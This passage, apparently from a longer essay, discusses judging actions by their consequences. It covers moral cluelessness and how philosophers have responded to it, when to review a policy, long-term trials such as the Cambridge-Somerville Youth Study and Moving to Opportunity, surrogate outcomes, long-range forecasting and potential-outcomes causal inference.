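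Many philosophers have abandoned the principle for this reason. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), Mason agrees that it has no independent defence. But she argues that we can't do without it in practical reasoning, so giving it up would mean giving up rationality in general, not just consequentialism.

Greaves answers Lenman more directly, arguing that the paradox shows the unrestricted principle is false but that a narrower version could still be true. Medical researchers already depend on one, she argues, because they have to start from some set of probabilities before a trial's results come in, and the standard choice favours no answer. Anyone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. Greaves admits that nobody knows how to state the correct restriction in general, but the dictator stories look like a safe case for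 applying the principle. Each story about helping the old lady has an exact counterpart about walking past her, whereas with the books, several ways of dividing the possibilities seem equally natural.

A forum essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, gives an argument that assumes less. A critic might object that a rescued child could be an ancestor of some future Hitler. The rescuer can answer that this is no reason against the rescue unless a future Hitler is more likely if the child lives than if she dies. Until the critic shows that it is, the expected value of the rescue remains one life saved.

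Cowen illustrates another of Lenman's objections with the D-Day landings. Commanders must choose between two beaches. The choice may decide the war, but they have no military reason to prefer either beach, and landing at one of them will break a dog's leg. Given what is at stake, Lenman doubts that the dog's injury gives them more than an extremely weak reason to choose the other beach. Cowen replaces the dog with a hundred civilians who will die at only one of the beaches. Almost everyone would then choose the other beach, although the commanders know no more about the war than before. We probably hesitate about the dog more because its leg seems to matter so little than because we don't know the future. Cowen also supposes that one beach would be better in the unlikely event of a windstorm. This is a good reason to choose that beach, because even slight evidence about a very large effect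 can matter more than certainty about a small one.

Lenman thinks agents should ordinarily treat invisible consequences as no moral concern of theirs. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* tests this with a magic box that, if opened, will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. Someone with no clue which it will be has no reason to open it or leave it shut, but it would be monstrous not to care. Lenman grants that such consequences matter, but argues that we can't sensibly raise Hitler's crimes when discussing the moral failings of a person who saved Hitler's distant ancestor. This claim about blame is hard to deny, and it absolves Kühberger as well as Hitler's parents.

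### When the reasons do not balance

Cluelessness means having no adequate basis for saying which of two acts has the better total consequences. Greaves calls it simple when any unforeseen effect we can imagine for one act is equally plausible for the other. It is complex when there are reasons to expect one act's unforeseen effects to be systematically better, other reasons to expect them to be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

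Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because nets prevent the deaths of young children, and their standard calculation counts little else. But children who survive grow up and have children themselves, and when fewer children die, parents may change how many they have. If the population ends up larger, it might speed up technological progress or exhaust resources. These effects could outweigh the benefit to the children, and there are serious arguments on both sides. The arguments don't cancel out like the dictator stories, because the case for thinking the world is overpopulated is not symmetrical with the case against. Inconclusive arguments on both sides don't justify giving each answer a probability of one half.

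Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, attach invented numbers to a choice between this charity and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children. The nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and the treat is worth 1 to a sick child. Future generations receive 50 if natural resources last and −100 if they run out. A donation to Make-A-Wish leaves the risk of their running out at 30%, so its expected value is

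$$1+0.7(50)+0.3(-100)=6.$$

If the risk after a donation for nets is $p$, the expected value of that donation is

$$10+50(1-p)-100p=60-150p.$$

Kollin and colleagues suppose that the evidence allows any value of $p$ from 30% to 80%, so the nets could be worth anything from 15 down to −60. The nets are the better choice only if $p$ is below 36%.

This donor's options are not exactly equal, because if they were, any small bonus would settle the choice. Raising the value of the nets to the child from 10 to 11 would only move the threshold from 36% to about 36.7%, which does not help someone who cannot say where in the range $p$ lies. Cowen notices something similar in comparisons of composers. If we judge Beethoven and Mozart to be roughly equal, discovering one more short piano piece by Beethoven does not oblige us to call him the greater composer.

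Greaves adds that everyday decisions often have this structure, including whether to have children and whether a government should go to war. Most people make them without feeling paralysed, and she is unsure whether donors should be any more troubled.

### Mogensen's permissive rule

The donor could pick a single value of $p$ and calculate expected value. Mogensen calls it naive to think this resolves cluelessness so easily, because one precise probability would greatly understate her ignorance. He represents her beliefs with a set of probability functions, each compatible with her evidence. He then applies the maximality rule, under which an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set.

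In the example with invented numbers, neither donation beats the other on every function, so the donor may choose either. Mogensen reaches the same conclusion about the real charities. He cites an estimate of roughly $4,500 to save a young child's life with nets and an average cost of about $7,500 for a Make-A-Wish treat, but argues that a donor who cares only about doing the most good still need not prefer the nets, because their indirect effects matter so much and are so hard to assess.

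Mogensen does not claim to have shown that maximality is correct, and he describes a flaw in it. With three or more options, it can permit an option that is not the best under any of the probability functions. For example, suppose A is worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it is dry, B is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it is dry, and C is always worth 4. Whatever the chance of rain, either A or B has an expected value of at least 5, which is more than C's. But neither A nor B beats C at every possible chance of rain, so maximality permits C.

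Grading acts by maximality would wrongly fail few of them and wrongly pass a great many. If the indirect effects of nets are as uncertain as Mogensen thinks, a reviewer who considered only consequences would struggle to fail someone who burned a shipment of them. A pass would mean that no alternative was better on every reasonable estimate, which is a much weaker claim than that the act was good. This may be all the evidence supports when a donor asks which charity to choose. A reviewer who needs to tell better conduct from worse will want to know whether some of the uncertainty can be removed.

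### Effects that follow reliably

Friederich (2025) argues in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* that many of an action's unseen effects can be set aside when judging it. He distinguishes sensitive from insensitive causes. Flicking a switch lights a lamp in almost any weather and whoever is in the room, so the connection is insensitive to background conditions. Suppose instead that helping an old lady alters the traffic, two strangers meet as a result, and they have a son called Max. This connection is extremely sensitive, because countless other details also had to be just right, and any of them could equally be called the cause of Max's existence.

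Friederich also loosens Greaves's definition of simple cluelessness. Greaves requires the unforeseeable effects to be exactly as likely whichever act one chooses, but helping the old lady makes it more likely that one will befriend her or fall in love with her son. Friederich therefore calls cluelessness simple when there is no reason to expect either act's unforeseeable effects to be substantially better than the other's. He argues that in most realistic cases of this kind, the effects depend on sensitive connections.

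He then separates three worries about nets. The first is that saving lives in poor countries will lead to ecological collapse. He replies that people predicted this decades ago, and since then life expectancy has risen and child mortality has fallen without a collapse on the scale they expected. The second is that nets have harmful side effects wherever charities distribute them, which researchers can check. The charity evaluator GiveWell examined whether nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets for nets, cause unequal treatment within communities or draw skilled workers away from more urgent tasks, and concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. The third is that one particular child will grow up to be a brutal military leader, which Friederich says we can ignore.

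A reviewer can't trace everything that followed from one donation, but a side effect that reliably follows from donated nets will also appear in other places that received them. The cheap lining in the water pipes also reliably causes harm, so the review should include that harm even though it is delayed.

Friederich's answer about ecological collapse is less secure, since fifty good years are only weak evidence about effects that might take two hundred. He ignores sensitive effects because we would otherwise hold people responsible for far too many things. That is a persuasive point about responsibility, but it does not show that such effects are small. Anyone judging an action by its actual results must still admit that these effects could reverse the verdict.

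Friederich also rejects Greaves's suggestion that donors might avoid complex cluelessness by choosing projects aimed at the far future. Research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example, could limit global warming, but it could also weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions. Evaluators can study the nets by examining the charity's record, but nobody has a comparable record for cooling the planet, and Friederich fears that even small trials might weaken that resolve.

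### Leaving out what nobody can assess

Many people would tell the donor to save the child from malaria and ignore effects she cannot assess. Kollin and colleagues turn this advice into a theory, which they call bracketing. In their example, the nets are clearly better for one child and the treat for the other, while the effect on future generations is meant to be unclear. The range they chose for $p$ does not quite make it unclear, because if the nets can never bring the risk below 30%, they can only be neutral or bad for the future. If the range starts at 20% instead, the future's expected value is between 20 and −70 with the nets and 5 with the treat, so neither option is clearly better for it. Setting the future aside leaves a value of 10 for the nets against 1 for the treat, so the donor should pay for the nets.

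The theory has two versions. Bottom-up bracketing sets aside each beneficiary for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. In *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026) calls it a "person-centered" response to cluelessness. Top-down bracketing bases the verdict on the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the combined comparison is clear.

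An invented case shows why the difference matters. An engineer can open a sluice gate before a storm, but she has no basis for estimating whether the storm will come from the east or the west. If she opens the gate and the storm comes from the east, Ann gains 20 and Bob loses 10. If it comes from the west, Ann loses 10 and Bob gains 20. Cal loses 1 either way. Under bottom-up bracketing, the engineer sets Ann and Bob aside because each might gain or lose, and she keeps the gate shut for Cal's sake. Yet opening it would do 9 units more good in total whichever way the storm came. Under top-down bracketing, she compares the options for all three people together and opens the gate. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up one can reject an option that is better in every possible circumstance.

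Both versions can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone who followed such a ranking might pay a little for each exchange and end up with her original option and less money. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of bracketing to sequences of choices avoids this. They also argue that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the far future.

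A reviewer who adopts bracketing can give definite verdicts where maximality would permit almost any act, but those verdicts no longer cover all of an act's consequences. She must also decide whether to go by her own ignorance or the donor's. By the time she judges the donation, she may know that the nets led to a larger population and that resources lasted. She should count these effects if she is judging the results, but not if she is judging the donor's choice, because the donor had no way to assess them.

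Bracketing can also reward people for not investigating. Suppose the town had no idea whether the cheap lining would raise or lower the risk of disease, because it had never had the lining tested. It could then set the future patients aside, count the $2 million it saved and approve the purchase. If a month of laboratory work would have shown whether the lining would raise or lower the risk, a reviewer should not accept the town's ignorance as a reason to leave the patients out.

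## Choose how long to wait and what to measure meanwhile

The town might have learned from laboratory work within a month whether its new pipe lining was dangerous. Other evidence comes only with time, and a reviewer who waits for it has to decide when to stop waiting.

Suppose a city can adopt one of two policies, and all their effects can be measured on a single scale. Policy A produces a gain of 10 in year 1, nothing in years 2 to 5, and a loss of 1 in each year from year 6 to year 40. Policy B produces a loss of 2 in year 1 and a gain of 0.5 in each year from year 2 to year 40.

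| Total up to the end of | Policy A | Policy B | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | −2 | A |
| Year 5 | 10 | 0 | A |
| Year 11 | 4 | 3 | A |
| Year 12 | 3 | 3.5 | B |
| Year 20 | −5 | 7.5 | B |
| Year 40 | −25 | 17.5 | B |

A reviewer who prefers A in year 5 has correctly added up everything that has happened so far. Her verdict is wrong only as a verdict on all forty years. Discounting later effects would put A ahead only if the rate were steep, above about 9.6% a year. At 3%, B is still ahead.

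Because the lead changes, whoever chooses the review date can determine the verdict. A supporter of A would publish in year 11, and an opponent would wait until year 12. Reviewers can prevent this by fixing the date before they see any results. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first striking difference makes a false positive more likely. If two policies are equally good, a single test at the usual 5% standard has a 5% chance of showing a difference. Five such tests, evenly spaced as results accumulate, have about a 14% chance of showing one at least once.

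### Why early scores can favour late harm

If a city chooses among many policies by their scores after five years, the later effects are a matter of luck only if they are unrelated to the early ones. But some policies raise early scores by postponing problems, and choosing by those scores can favor such policies. For example, a transport authority can improve this year's accounts by putting off repairs to its bridges.

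A small model shows what happens. Let $g$ be a policy's real merit, which helps equally before and after the review. Let $b$ be the benefit it borrows from the future, where each unit borrowed costs $k$ units later. A negative $b$ is an investment, like B's first-year cost. Then

$$\text{early score}=g+b,\qquad \text{later effect}=g-kb.$$

Suppose that $g$ and $b$ vary independently across policies, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among policies with an early score of $e$, merit and borrowing then contribute equally on average, so $g$ and $b$ each average $e/2$. The expected later effect is $(1-k)e/2$, and the expected total is $(3-k)e/2$.

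When $k$ is 1, the early score does not predict later effects. When $k$ is between 1 and 3, policies with high early scores tend to do harm later, but less harm than the good they did at first. When $k$ is above 3, the policies with the best early scores are on average the worst overall. Policy A gains 10 and then loses 35, which is 3.5 times what it gained.

Choosing from more candidates makes this worse. With $k=5$, the better early scorer of two policies has an expected total of about −0.8. The best early scorer of a hundred has an expected total of about −3.5, because it tends to have borrowed more. This can happen without anyone intending the harm or knowing about it. The model's main assumption is that merit and borrowing vary equally. Where borrowing is rare or difficult, early scores remain a good guide, so a reviewer should ask how easily someone could have raised the early score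 in ways that worsen later results.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Researchers have reviewed one programme, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, at intervals for more than seventy years. Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, began planning it in 1935. According to *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022), he was appalled by research showing that 80% of men from a Massachusetts reformatory went on to reoffend. He wanted to reach boys before they got into trouble, through what he called "directed friendship". He also wanted to know whether this worked, and the study became the first randomised experiment in criminology.

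Schools, welfare agencies, churches and the police referred boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of two Massachusetts cities. The organisers chose similar numbers of boys rated "difficult" and "average", so that taking part would not label a boy a delinquent. Psychologists rated the boys on 142 characteristics and sorted 650 of the boys into 325 matched pairs. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would get the programme.

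The study had two lapses. The organisers matched eight boys after the programme had started, and they put brothers in the same group, which affected 40 boys. In 1942 wartime shortages forced them to cut the study to 253 pairs, but they dropped both members of a pair together, which helped to keep the groups comparable.

The programme ran from June 1939 to the end of 1945. Counsellors visited each boy about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They took the boys on trips, helped them with reading and arithmetic, and advised their families. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) reports that over half the boys had tutoring, more than 100 had medical or psychiatric attention, and almost half went to summer camps. The control group got no special services.

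The first review, in 1948, used all 325 original pairs. It found that 96 boys from the programme and 92 controls had appeared in court, on 264 and 216 charges respectively. In 1956 Joan McCord and William McCord compared the remaining 253 pairs. In the treated group, 107 had a conviction for a serious crime, compared with 95 of the controls, but the controls had more convictions in total, 344 against 315. None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them.

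People often summarise these two reviews as finding no effect, but they were too small to establish that. In 1956 about 42% of the treated men had a serious conviction, against 38% of the controls. Ignoring the pairing, the data are reasonably compatible with anything from 4 percentage points fewer convicted men among the treated to 13 points more (a rough 95% confidence interval). The programme could have turned one boy in eight into a serious offender, and the McCords might still have reported no significant difference.

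Joan McCord returned to the study in 1975 and eventually traced 98% of the men. Many remembered their counsellors warmly. Her research assistant recalls in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that some said they would have gone to prison without their counsellors. McCord (1990) reports in *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts* that two-thirds of those who answered her questionnaire thought the programme had helped.

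The records suggested the opposite. McCord counted a man's outcome as undesirable if he had a conviction for a serious crime, had died before 35, or had a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. This was true of 42% of the treated group and 32% of the controls. The treated men also had less prestigious jobs and more stress-related illness, especially high blood pressure and heart trouble. According to Freakonomics Radio, McCord was so surprised that she restarted the analysis from scratch.

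A reviewer who relied on the participants' opinions would have approved the programme with confidence. The men could describe their counsellors accurately, but none of them had lived the same life without one, so they had no way to notice that a similar group left out of the programme was doing better.

The evidence of harm has two weaknesses. A difference of ten percentage points among about 500 men is unlikely to be chance if it is the only measure considered, but McCord examined many. Also, one of the best-known findings, that treated men were more likely to commit a second crime, compares only those who had committed a first. The coin toss made the two whole groups comparable, but not necessarily the offenders within them, because the programme could have affected who became an offender.

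The groups may also have differed slightly from the start. Welsh and colleagues cite a later examination of 20 characteristics recorded before the programme. All the differences were small, but 19 of them favoured the controls. Because the characteristics overlap, this is weaker evidence of an imbalance than 19 independent differences would be, but the imbalance could account for part of the gap.

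McCord first suggested that the programme had raised the boys' expectations without giving them the means to fulfil them. She later found support for a different explanation, that boys at the summer camps had taught each other bad behaviour. But counsellors chose who went to camp and may have sent the boys who were already most troubled, so comparing campers with their matched partners is less reliable than comparing the two whole groups.

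### What seventy-two years added

Welsh and others resumed the search in 2016, when the surviving men were in their eighties and nineties. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) reports that they confirmed the deaths of 446 of the 506 men, 231 from the programme and 215 from the control group. The median age at death was 69 among the treated men and 70 among the controls.

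| Measure | Treated men's risk relative to controls | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dead by the latest follow-up | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.11 |
| Dead before 40 | 1.15 | 0.55 to 2.43 |
| Death from an unnatural cause | 1.19 | 0.65 to 2.18 |
| Rate of death over the whole period | 1.18 | 0.98 to 1.41 |

Welsh and colleagues conclude that the harmful effect on mortality seen in middle age did not appear in old age. None of the four differences is statistically significant, but all are in the direction of harm. The last interval ranges from a death rate 2% lower among the treated men to one 41% higher. These results do not confirm the earlier finding, but they are far from showing that the programme was harmless.

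The ratio in the first row would have been close to 1 almost regardless of the programme's effect. After 72 years most people are dead, and after another twenty all of them will be, so the ratio approaches 1 even if one group died much younger. A follow-up period can therefore be too long for a measure as well as too short. The last row is more informative because it accounts for when each man died.

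New deaths in old age also could not have changed McCord's finding about deaths before 35, because the youngest boys turned 35 in about 1969 and all of those deaths had already happened when she looked. The later analysis used 40 as its main cutoff, along with others up to 65. Welsh has suggested that the early deaths may have been "a singular event", which would make them a poor guide to the programme's general effect. That would weaken the case that the programme killed people, but it would not affect McCord's findings about alcoholism and mental illness, which the 2019 study did not re-examine.

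Reversals this dramatic seem to be unusual. *Long-Term Follow-Ups of Criminological Experiments* (2021) reviews twenty experiments with follow-ups of 10 to 72 years. The effects were generally good and often lasted, though some were harmful and some grew or shrank over time. A reviewer who sees an early benefit should usually expect some of it to remain, but allow for serious exceptions.

### Gains that appeared after twenty years

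Delay can also lead people to judge a successful programme a failure, as nearly happened with Moving to Opportunity. Between 1994 and 1998, this American experiment enrolled 4,604 poor families living in public or subsidised housing in five cities and assigned them by lottery to three groups. One group received rent vouchers that, for the first year, they could use only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%. Another received ordinary vouchers, and a control group received none.

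The official evaluation followed the families for 10 to 15 years. *Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing*, a summary from the US housing department (HUD), reports that families who moved felt safer and that women had some improvements in mental and physical health. But the evaluators found no discernible benefit to employment or economic self-sufficiency, for adults or children, so a reviewer who cared mainly about income would have judged the programme a failure.

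In *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (2016), Chetty, Hendren and Katz revisited the experiment using tax records up to 2012. By then, children who were under 13 when their families entered the lottery had reached their mid-twenties. Those whose families had been offered the restricted voucher earned $1,624 a year more than the controls. Only 48% of these families had used the voucher, and the estimated gain for the children who moved was $3,477, or 31% of the controls' average income. They were also more likely to go to college.

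For children aged 13 to 18 at the time of the lottery, the offer appeared to lower income by $967, although most of the differences in this age group were not statistically significant. Chetty and colleagues suggest that moving disrupts teenagers' friendships, and that they then have too few years in the new neighbourhood to make up for it. Averaged over equal numbers of younger and older children, the gain would be only about $330, a fifth of what the younger children gained. Researchers therefore needed both later data and a split by age to see the gain. When Chetty and colleagues used only data up to 2008 and did not separate the children by age, they too found no effect.

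There are good reasons to believe this result, even though dividing people into groups after the event can produce false patterns. Chetty and Hendren had already found, in a separate study of more than five million families, that each extra childhood year in a better area helps, so the researchers expected younger children to gain more before they analysed the data. The result also held in a test that allowed for the many subgroups earlier researchers had examined.

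Children who moved younger also spent longer in the new area, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of extra years there from the difficulty of moving as a teenager. Under either explanation, the finding that young children gain more is useful to a city deciding which families to help first.

### What waiting costs

A study that loses 3% of its remaining participants each year will have 54% of its original participants after twenty years and 30% after forty. The people it loses may differ from those who stay, since people who are ill, in prison or constantly moving are harder to find.

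Researchers can check how much the missing people could matter by assuming outcomes for them that would shrink the gap between the groups. By 1979 McCord had lost track of only five treated men and seven controls. Even if all seven missing controls had had an undesirable outcome and none of the five treated men had, the gap would have shrunk only from ten percentage points to about seven. In the 72-year follow-up, five treated men and thirteen controls were missing. Known deaths made up 91% of everyone who entered the treated group and 85% of everyone who entered the control group, a gap of six points. If all the missing men had died too, the gap would be about three. Welsh and colleagues avoided this distortion by dropping every pair with a missing member, which left a smaller sample.

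The world also changes while reviewers wait, so the longer a trial lasts, the less its results apply to current programmes. The Cambridge-Somerville boys were more than 90% white and grew up during the Depression and the Second World War. What happened to them is good evidence about that programme, but a mentoring scheme today would have different counsellors, families and risks.

Some decisions cannot wait. A child who is eight when a trial starts will be an adult by the time its earnings results are available, so her family must decide whether to move before seeing them. If a policy is good, everyone who goes without it during the review also misses its benefits.

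Whether to act first and review later depends largely on whether the act can be undone. Suppose the city adopts policy A, sees the first loss in year 6, and switches to B in year 7. If A's losses stop when the city abandons it, the total after forty years is 23.5, compared with 17.5 from choosing B at the start. If A's losses continue after the switch, as they would if people had already absorbed a slow poison, the total is −10.5. Starting with A therefore has the higher expected total only if the chance that its losses would stop is above about 82%.

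A city can sometimes get most of the benefit of a long wait from a shorter one by trying the policy on a small group several years before adopting it widely. The first group's results then always arrive before everyone else's. This works if the pilot is large enough to reveal the harm and the city is still willing to stop the policy once thousands of people depend on it.

### Surrogate outcomes

When the important result is years away, researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, an early result that stands in for the later one. Doctors may judge a heart drug by blood pressure instead of deaths, and schools may judge a teaching method by test scores instead of later earnings. Chetty and colleagues used early earnings to estimate that moving a young child would raise her lifetime earnings by about $302,000. The children in the study were only in their twenties, so most of that sum was a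 projection.

It isn't enough that the surrogate predicts the result. The statistician Ross Prentice stated a stricter condition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Let $Z$ be the treatment a patient gets, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome. Besides $S$ being informative about $T$, Prentice's condition requires that

$$P(T\mid S,Z)=P(T\mid S).$$

In words, once we know a patient's surrogate reading, learning which treatment she received should tell us nothing more about her prospects. The condition fails if the treatment affects the outcome in some way that the surrogate does not register. In a simple linear case,

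$$\text{effect on }T=\beta\times(\text{effect on }S)+\gamma,$$

where $\beta$ is the benefit of each unit of improvement in the surrogate and $\gamma$ is everything the treatment does by other routes. A reviewer who looks only at the surrogate is assuming that $\gamma$ is zero.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning about relying on surrogate outcomes. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors prescribed them, reasonably expecting to prevent deaths. CAST first selected patients in whom the drugs had worked as judged by the surrogate, the suppression of extra beats. It then randomly assigned these patients to continue with one of the drugs or take a placebo.

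Debra Echt and colleagues published the results in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The drugs probably suppressed the harmless-looking extra beats while making a fatal rhythm more likely in damaged hearts. In the equation, $\beta$ may have been positive, but $\gamma$ was negative and larger in magnitude.

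A treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the result even if it works only through the surrogate. Suppose 80 robust patients each gain one point on a measure of health, which adds one day to each of their lives. Another 20 frail patients each lose one point, which takes ten days from each of their lives. The average score rises by 0.6, which hides who gained and who lost, but the patients lose a total of 120 days of life.

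In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang combine several surrogates to try to make them more dependable. They first work out a formula that predicts long-term outcomes from early measures, using data on people for whom both are known. They then apply the formula to a newer experiment that has only the early measures so far. The predicted long-term outcome is the surrogate index, and the difference between the treated and control groups' average index is the estimate of the long-term effect.

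Suppose past records show that each extra dollar of first-year earnings predicts an extra 50 cents of earnings in year ten, and that having a job at the end of the first year predicts an extra $4,000. A training scheme raises first-year earnings by $1,000 on average and employment by five percentage points, so the index predicts a gain of $500 + $200 = $700 in year ten. If the scheme also steers people into a trade that will collapse in year eight, and this lowers year-ten earnings by an average of $1,200 that none of the early measures reflect, the real effect is a loss of $500.

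The method still needs a condition like Prentice's, but for the whole set of surrogates. This is easier to satisfy, because one measure may capture a route that another misses. The method also needs the link between early and late outcomes to be the same in the old records and the new experiment. Athey and colleagues tested it on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. Using employment from only the first year and a half, they could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the actual outcomes.

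That saves a lot of time, but employment next year resembles employment in nine years much more closely than a child's schooling resembles her income as an adult. The official evaluation of Moving to Opportunity found few positive effects on education, so a formula based on educational results would probably have predicted little gain in earnings for the younger children, who in fact gained a good deal. For Cambridge-Somerville, the participants' gratitude would have been a tempting surrogate, but it would have wrongly suggested that the program helped them.

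People can tell whether a surrogate works only after seeing the final results of at least a few earlier treatments. Later reviewers benefit from that wait if their treatment works in a similar way. For the town's pipes, the amount of lining that dissolves into the water would be a sensible surrogate if the disease comes from swallowing it, but a survey of how the water tastes would not be, even if it gave results quickly.

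### How far ahead people can forecast

If no surrogate is trustworthy, a reviewer might ask experts to predict the late effects. Very few people have recorded precise predictions about events decades away and had them checked. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected one such set in 1988 and 1997. He asked specialists and generalists for probabilities over the next 5, 10 and 25 years on two slow-moving subjects, the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders.

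*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy declined in both subjects as the forecasts looked further ahead, and it declined faster for borders, where specialists had no advantage even at short range. So long-range forecasting can sometimes succeed, depending on the subject.

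These questions were chosen to give forecasters a fair chance, since borders and nuclear arsenals seldom change. But because change is rare, raw accuracy is misleading. Forecasters are often graded by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If 5% of countries change their borders in 25 years, a forecaster who says 5% for every country scores 0.0475, which looks excellent even though she has not distinguished one country from another. It is more useful to compare forecasters' scores with the score from this base rate. Even that comparison relies on few independent tests, because one event, such as the break-up of the Soviet Union, settles many border questions at once.

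In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a larger exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions, to estimate, among other things, the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

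Nobody can score the estimates for 2100 yet, but by 2025 the institute could check the tournament's short-range questions. The superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate overall, which gave no strong reason to trust either group's figure for 2100. Both had badly underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%.

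AI systems have become serious forecasters. The institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares them with people on questions whose answers are not yet known. In October 2025 it reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and a straight-line projection suggested that models would match superforecasters around November 2026. But these scores come mostly from events days or months away. If an AI system beats every human on them, it will have shown skill at that range, but its forecasts for 2050 will still be unscored.

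Developers could test an AI model's long-range forecasts without waiting by training it only on text written before 2000, asking it about the following 25 years, and grading its answers against what happened. They would have to keep every trace of later events out of the training text, which is difficult, and the test would still cover only one stretch of history. Even so, this could produce thousands of scored long-range forecasts, far more than people have recorded.

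Good short-range forecasting is some evidence of good long-range forecasting when the same process determines both the near and the distant outcomes. Suppose a dam's yearly risk of failure is constant, and one forecaster puts it at 1% while another puts it at 2%. Over 25 years, these become 22% and 40%. Records from a few hundred similar dams would soon show which forecaster is closer, and that forecaster's 25-year estimate would deserve more trust too. Likewise, someone whose "90% certain" predictions about the near future come true half the time is probably overconfident about distant events too.

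The inference fails when a new effect starts later. On the day the city adopts policy A, two forecasters might both predict a gain of 10 in the first year and nothing for the next four. One expects no effect after that, while the other expects a loss of 1 every year from year 6. At the end of year 5 both have perfect records, so the city can distinguish between them only by their reasons. If the second forecaster can name an early sign of the predicted loss, such as a crack or a chemical in the blood, the city can look for it now.

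## Compare with what would have happened otherwise

After forty years, a perfect record might show 1,050 cases of the disease in the town, but not how many there would have been with the old pipe lining. The effect of the new lining is the difference between the two numbers.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians express this by giving each person two results. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out a model that he credits to Donald Rubin's work from 1974 onwards. Let $Y_t(u)$ be the result that person $u$ would have with a treatment, and $Y_c(u)$ the result she would have with some alternative. These are her potential outcomes, and the effect of the treatment on her is

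$$Y_t(u)-Y_c(u).$$

An action's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Only one of those outcomes occurs, so nobody can observe the difference. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In one of his examples, a child spends a year on a new arithmetic course. Her test score shows how she did with that course, but not how she would have done that year with the old one.

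An effect is always relative to an alternative. A new pipe lining has one effect compared with the old lining and another compared with bare pipe, so a reviewer has to name the alternative before asking what the lining did.

Holland describes two ways round the problem. The "scientific" solution assumes that some things stay the same. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on is confident that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment ago. If the light had been going on and off all evening, she would be less sure. The "statistical" solution gives up on the individual and estimates an average over a population:

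$$T=E(Y_t)-E(Y_c).$$

The two averages can come from different people. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the untreated group's average outcome is roughly what the treated group's would have been without treatment. The Cambridge-Somerville study used coin tosses for this purpose.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose that in a very large trial, half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated patients. The average effect is zero, but the treatment might affect nobody or everybody.

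| Type of patient | If the treatment affects nobody | If it affects everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 0% |
| Recovers only with treatment | 0% | 50% |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0% | 50% |
| Recovers neither way | 50% | 0% |
| **Recoveries in the treated group** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **Recoveries in the untreated group** | **50%** | **50%** |

Any mixture of the two columns fits the trial equally well. Enrolling more patients would measure the two recovery rates more precisely, but it would not show which column is true. In general, if a share $p_1$ recover with treatment and $p_0$ without it, the share whom the treatment harms satisfies

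$$\max(0,\,p_0-p_1)\;\le\;\text{share harmed}\;\le\;\min(p_0,\,1-p_1).$$

The upper limit holds because a harmed patient must be someone who would recover if untreated but not if treated. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) concludes that a change with no average effect should not be called harmless.

A patient who knows nothing else about herself can ignore this, since her chance of recovery is one half either way. But if the treatment affects everybody and doctors could learn to tell the two types of patient apart, they could treat only those it helps, and every patient would recover.

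Kallus narrows the range by using what researchers know about patients before treatment. Suppose half the patients are young and half are old, and that the recovery rate is 90% among the young and 10% among the old, with or without treatment. The treatment can harm at most 10% of each age group, so the range for the share of all patients harmed shrinks from 0–50% to 0–10%.

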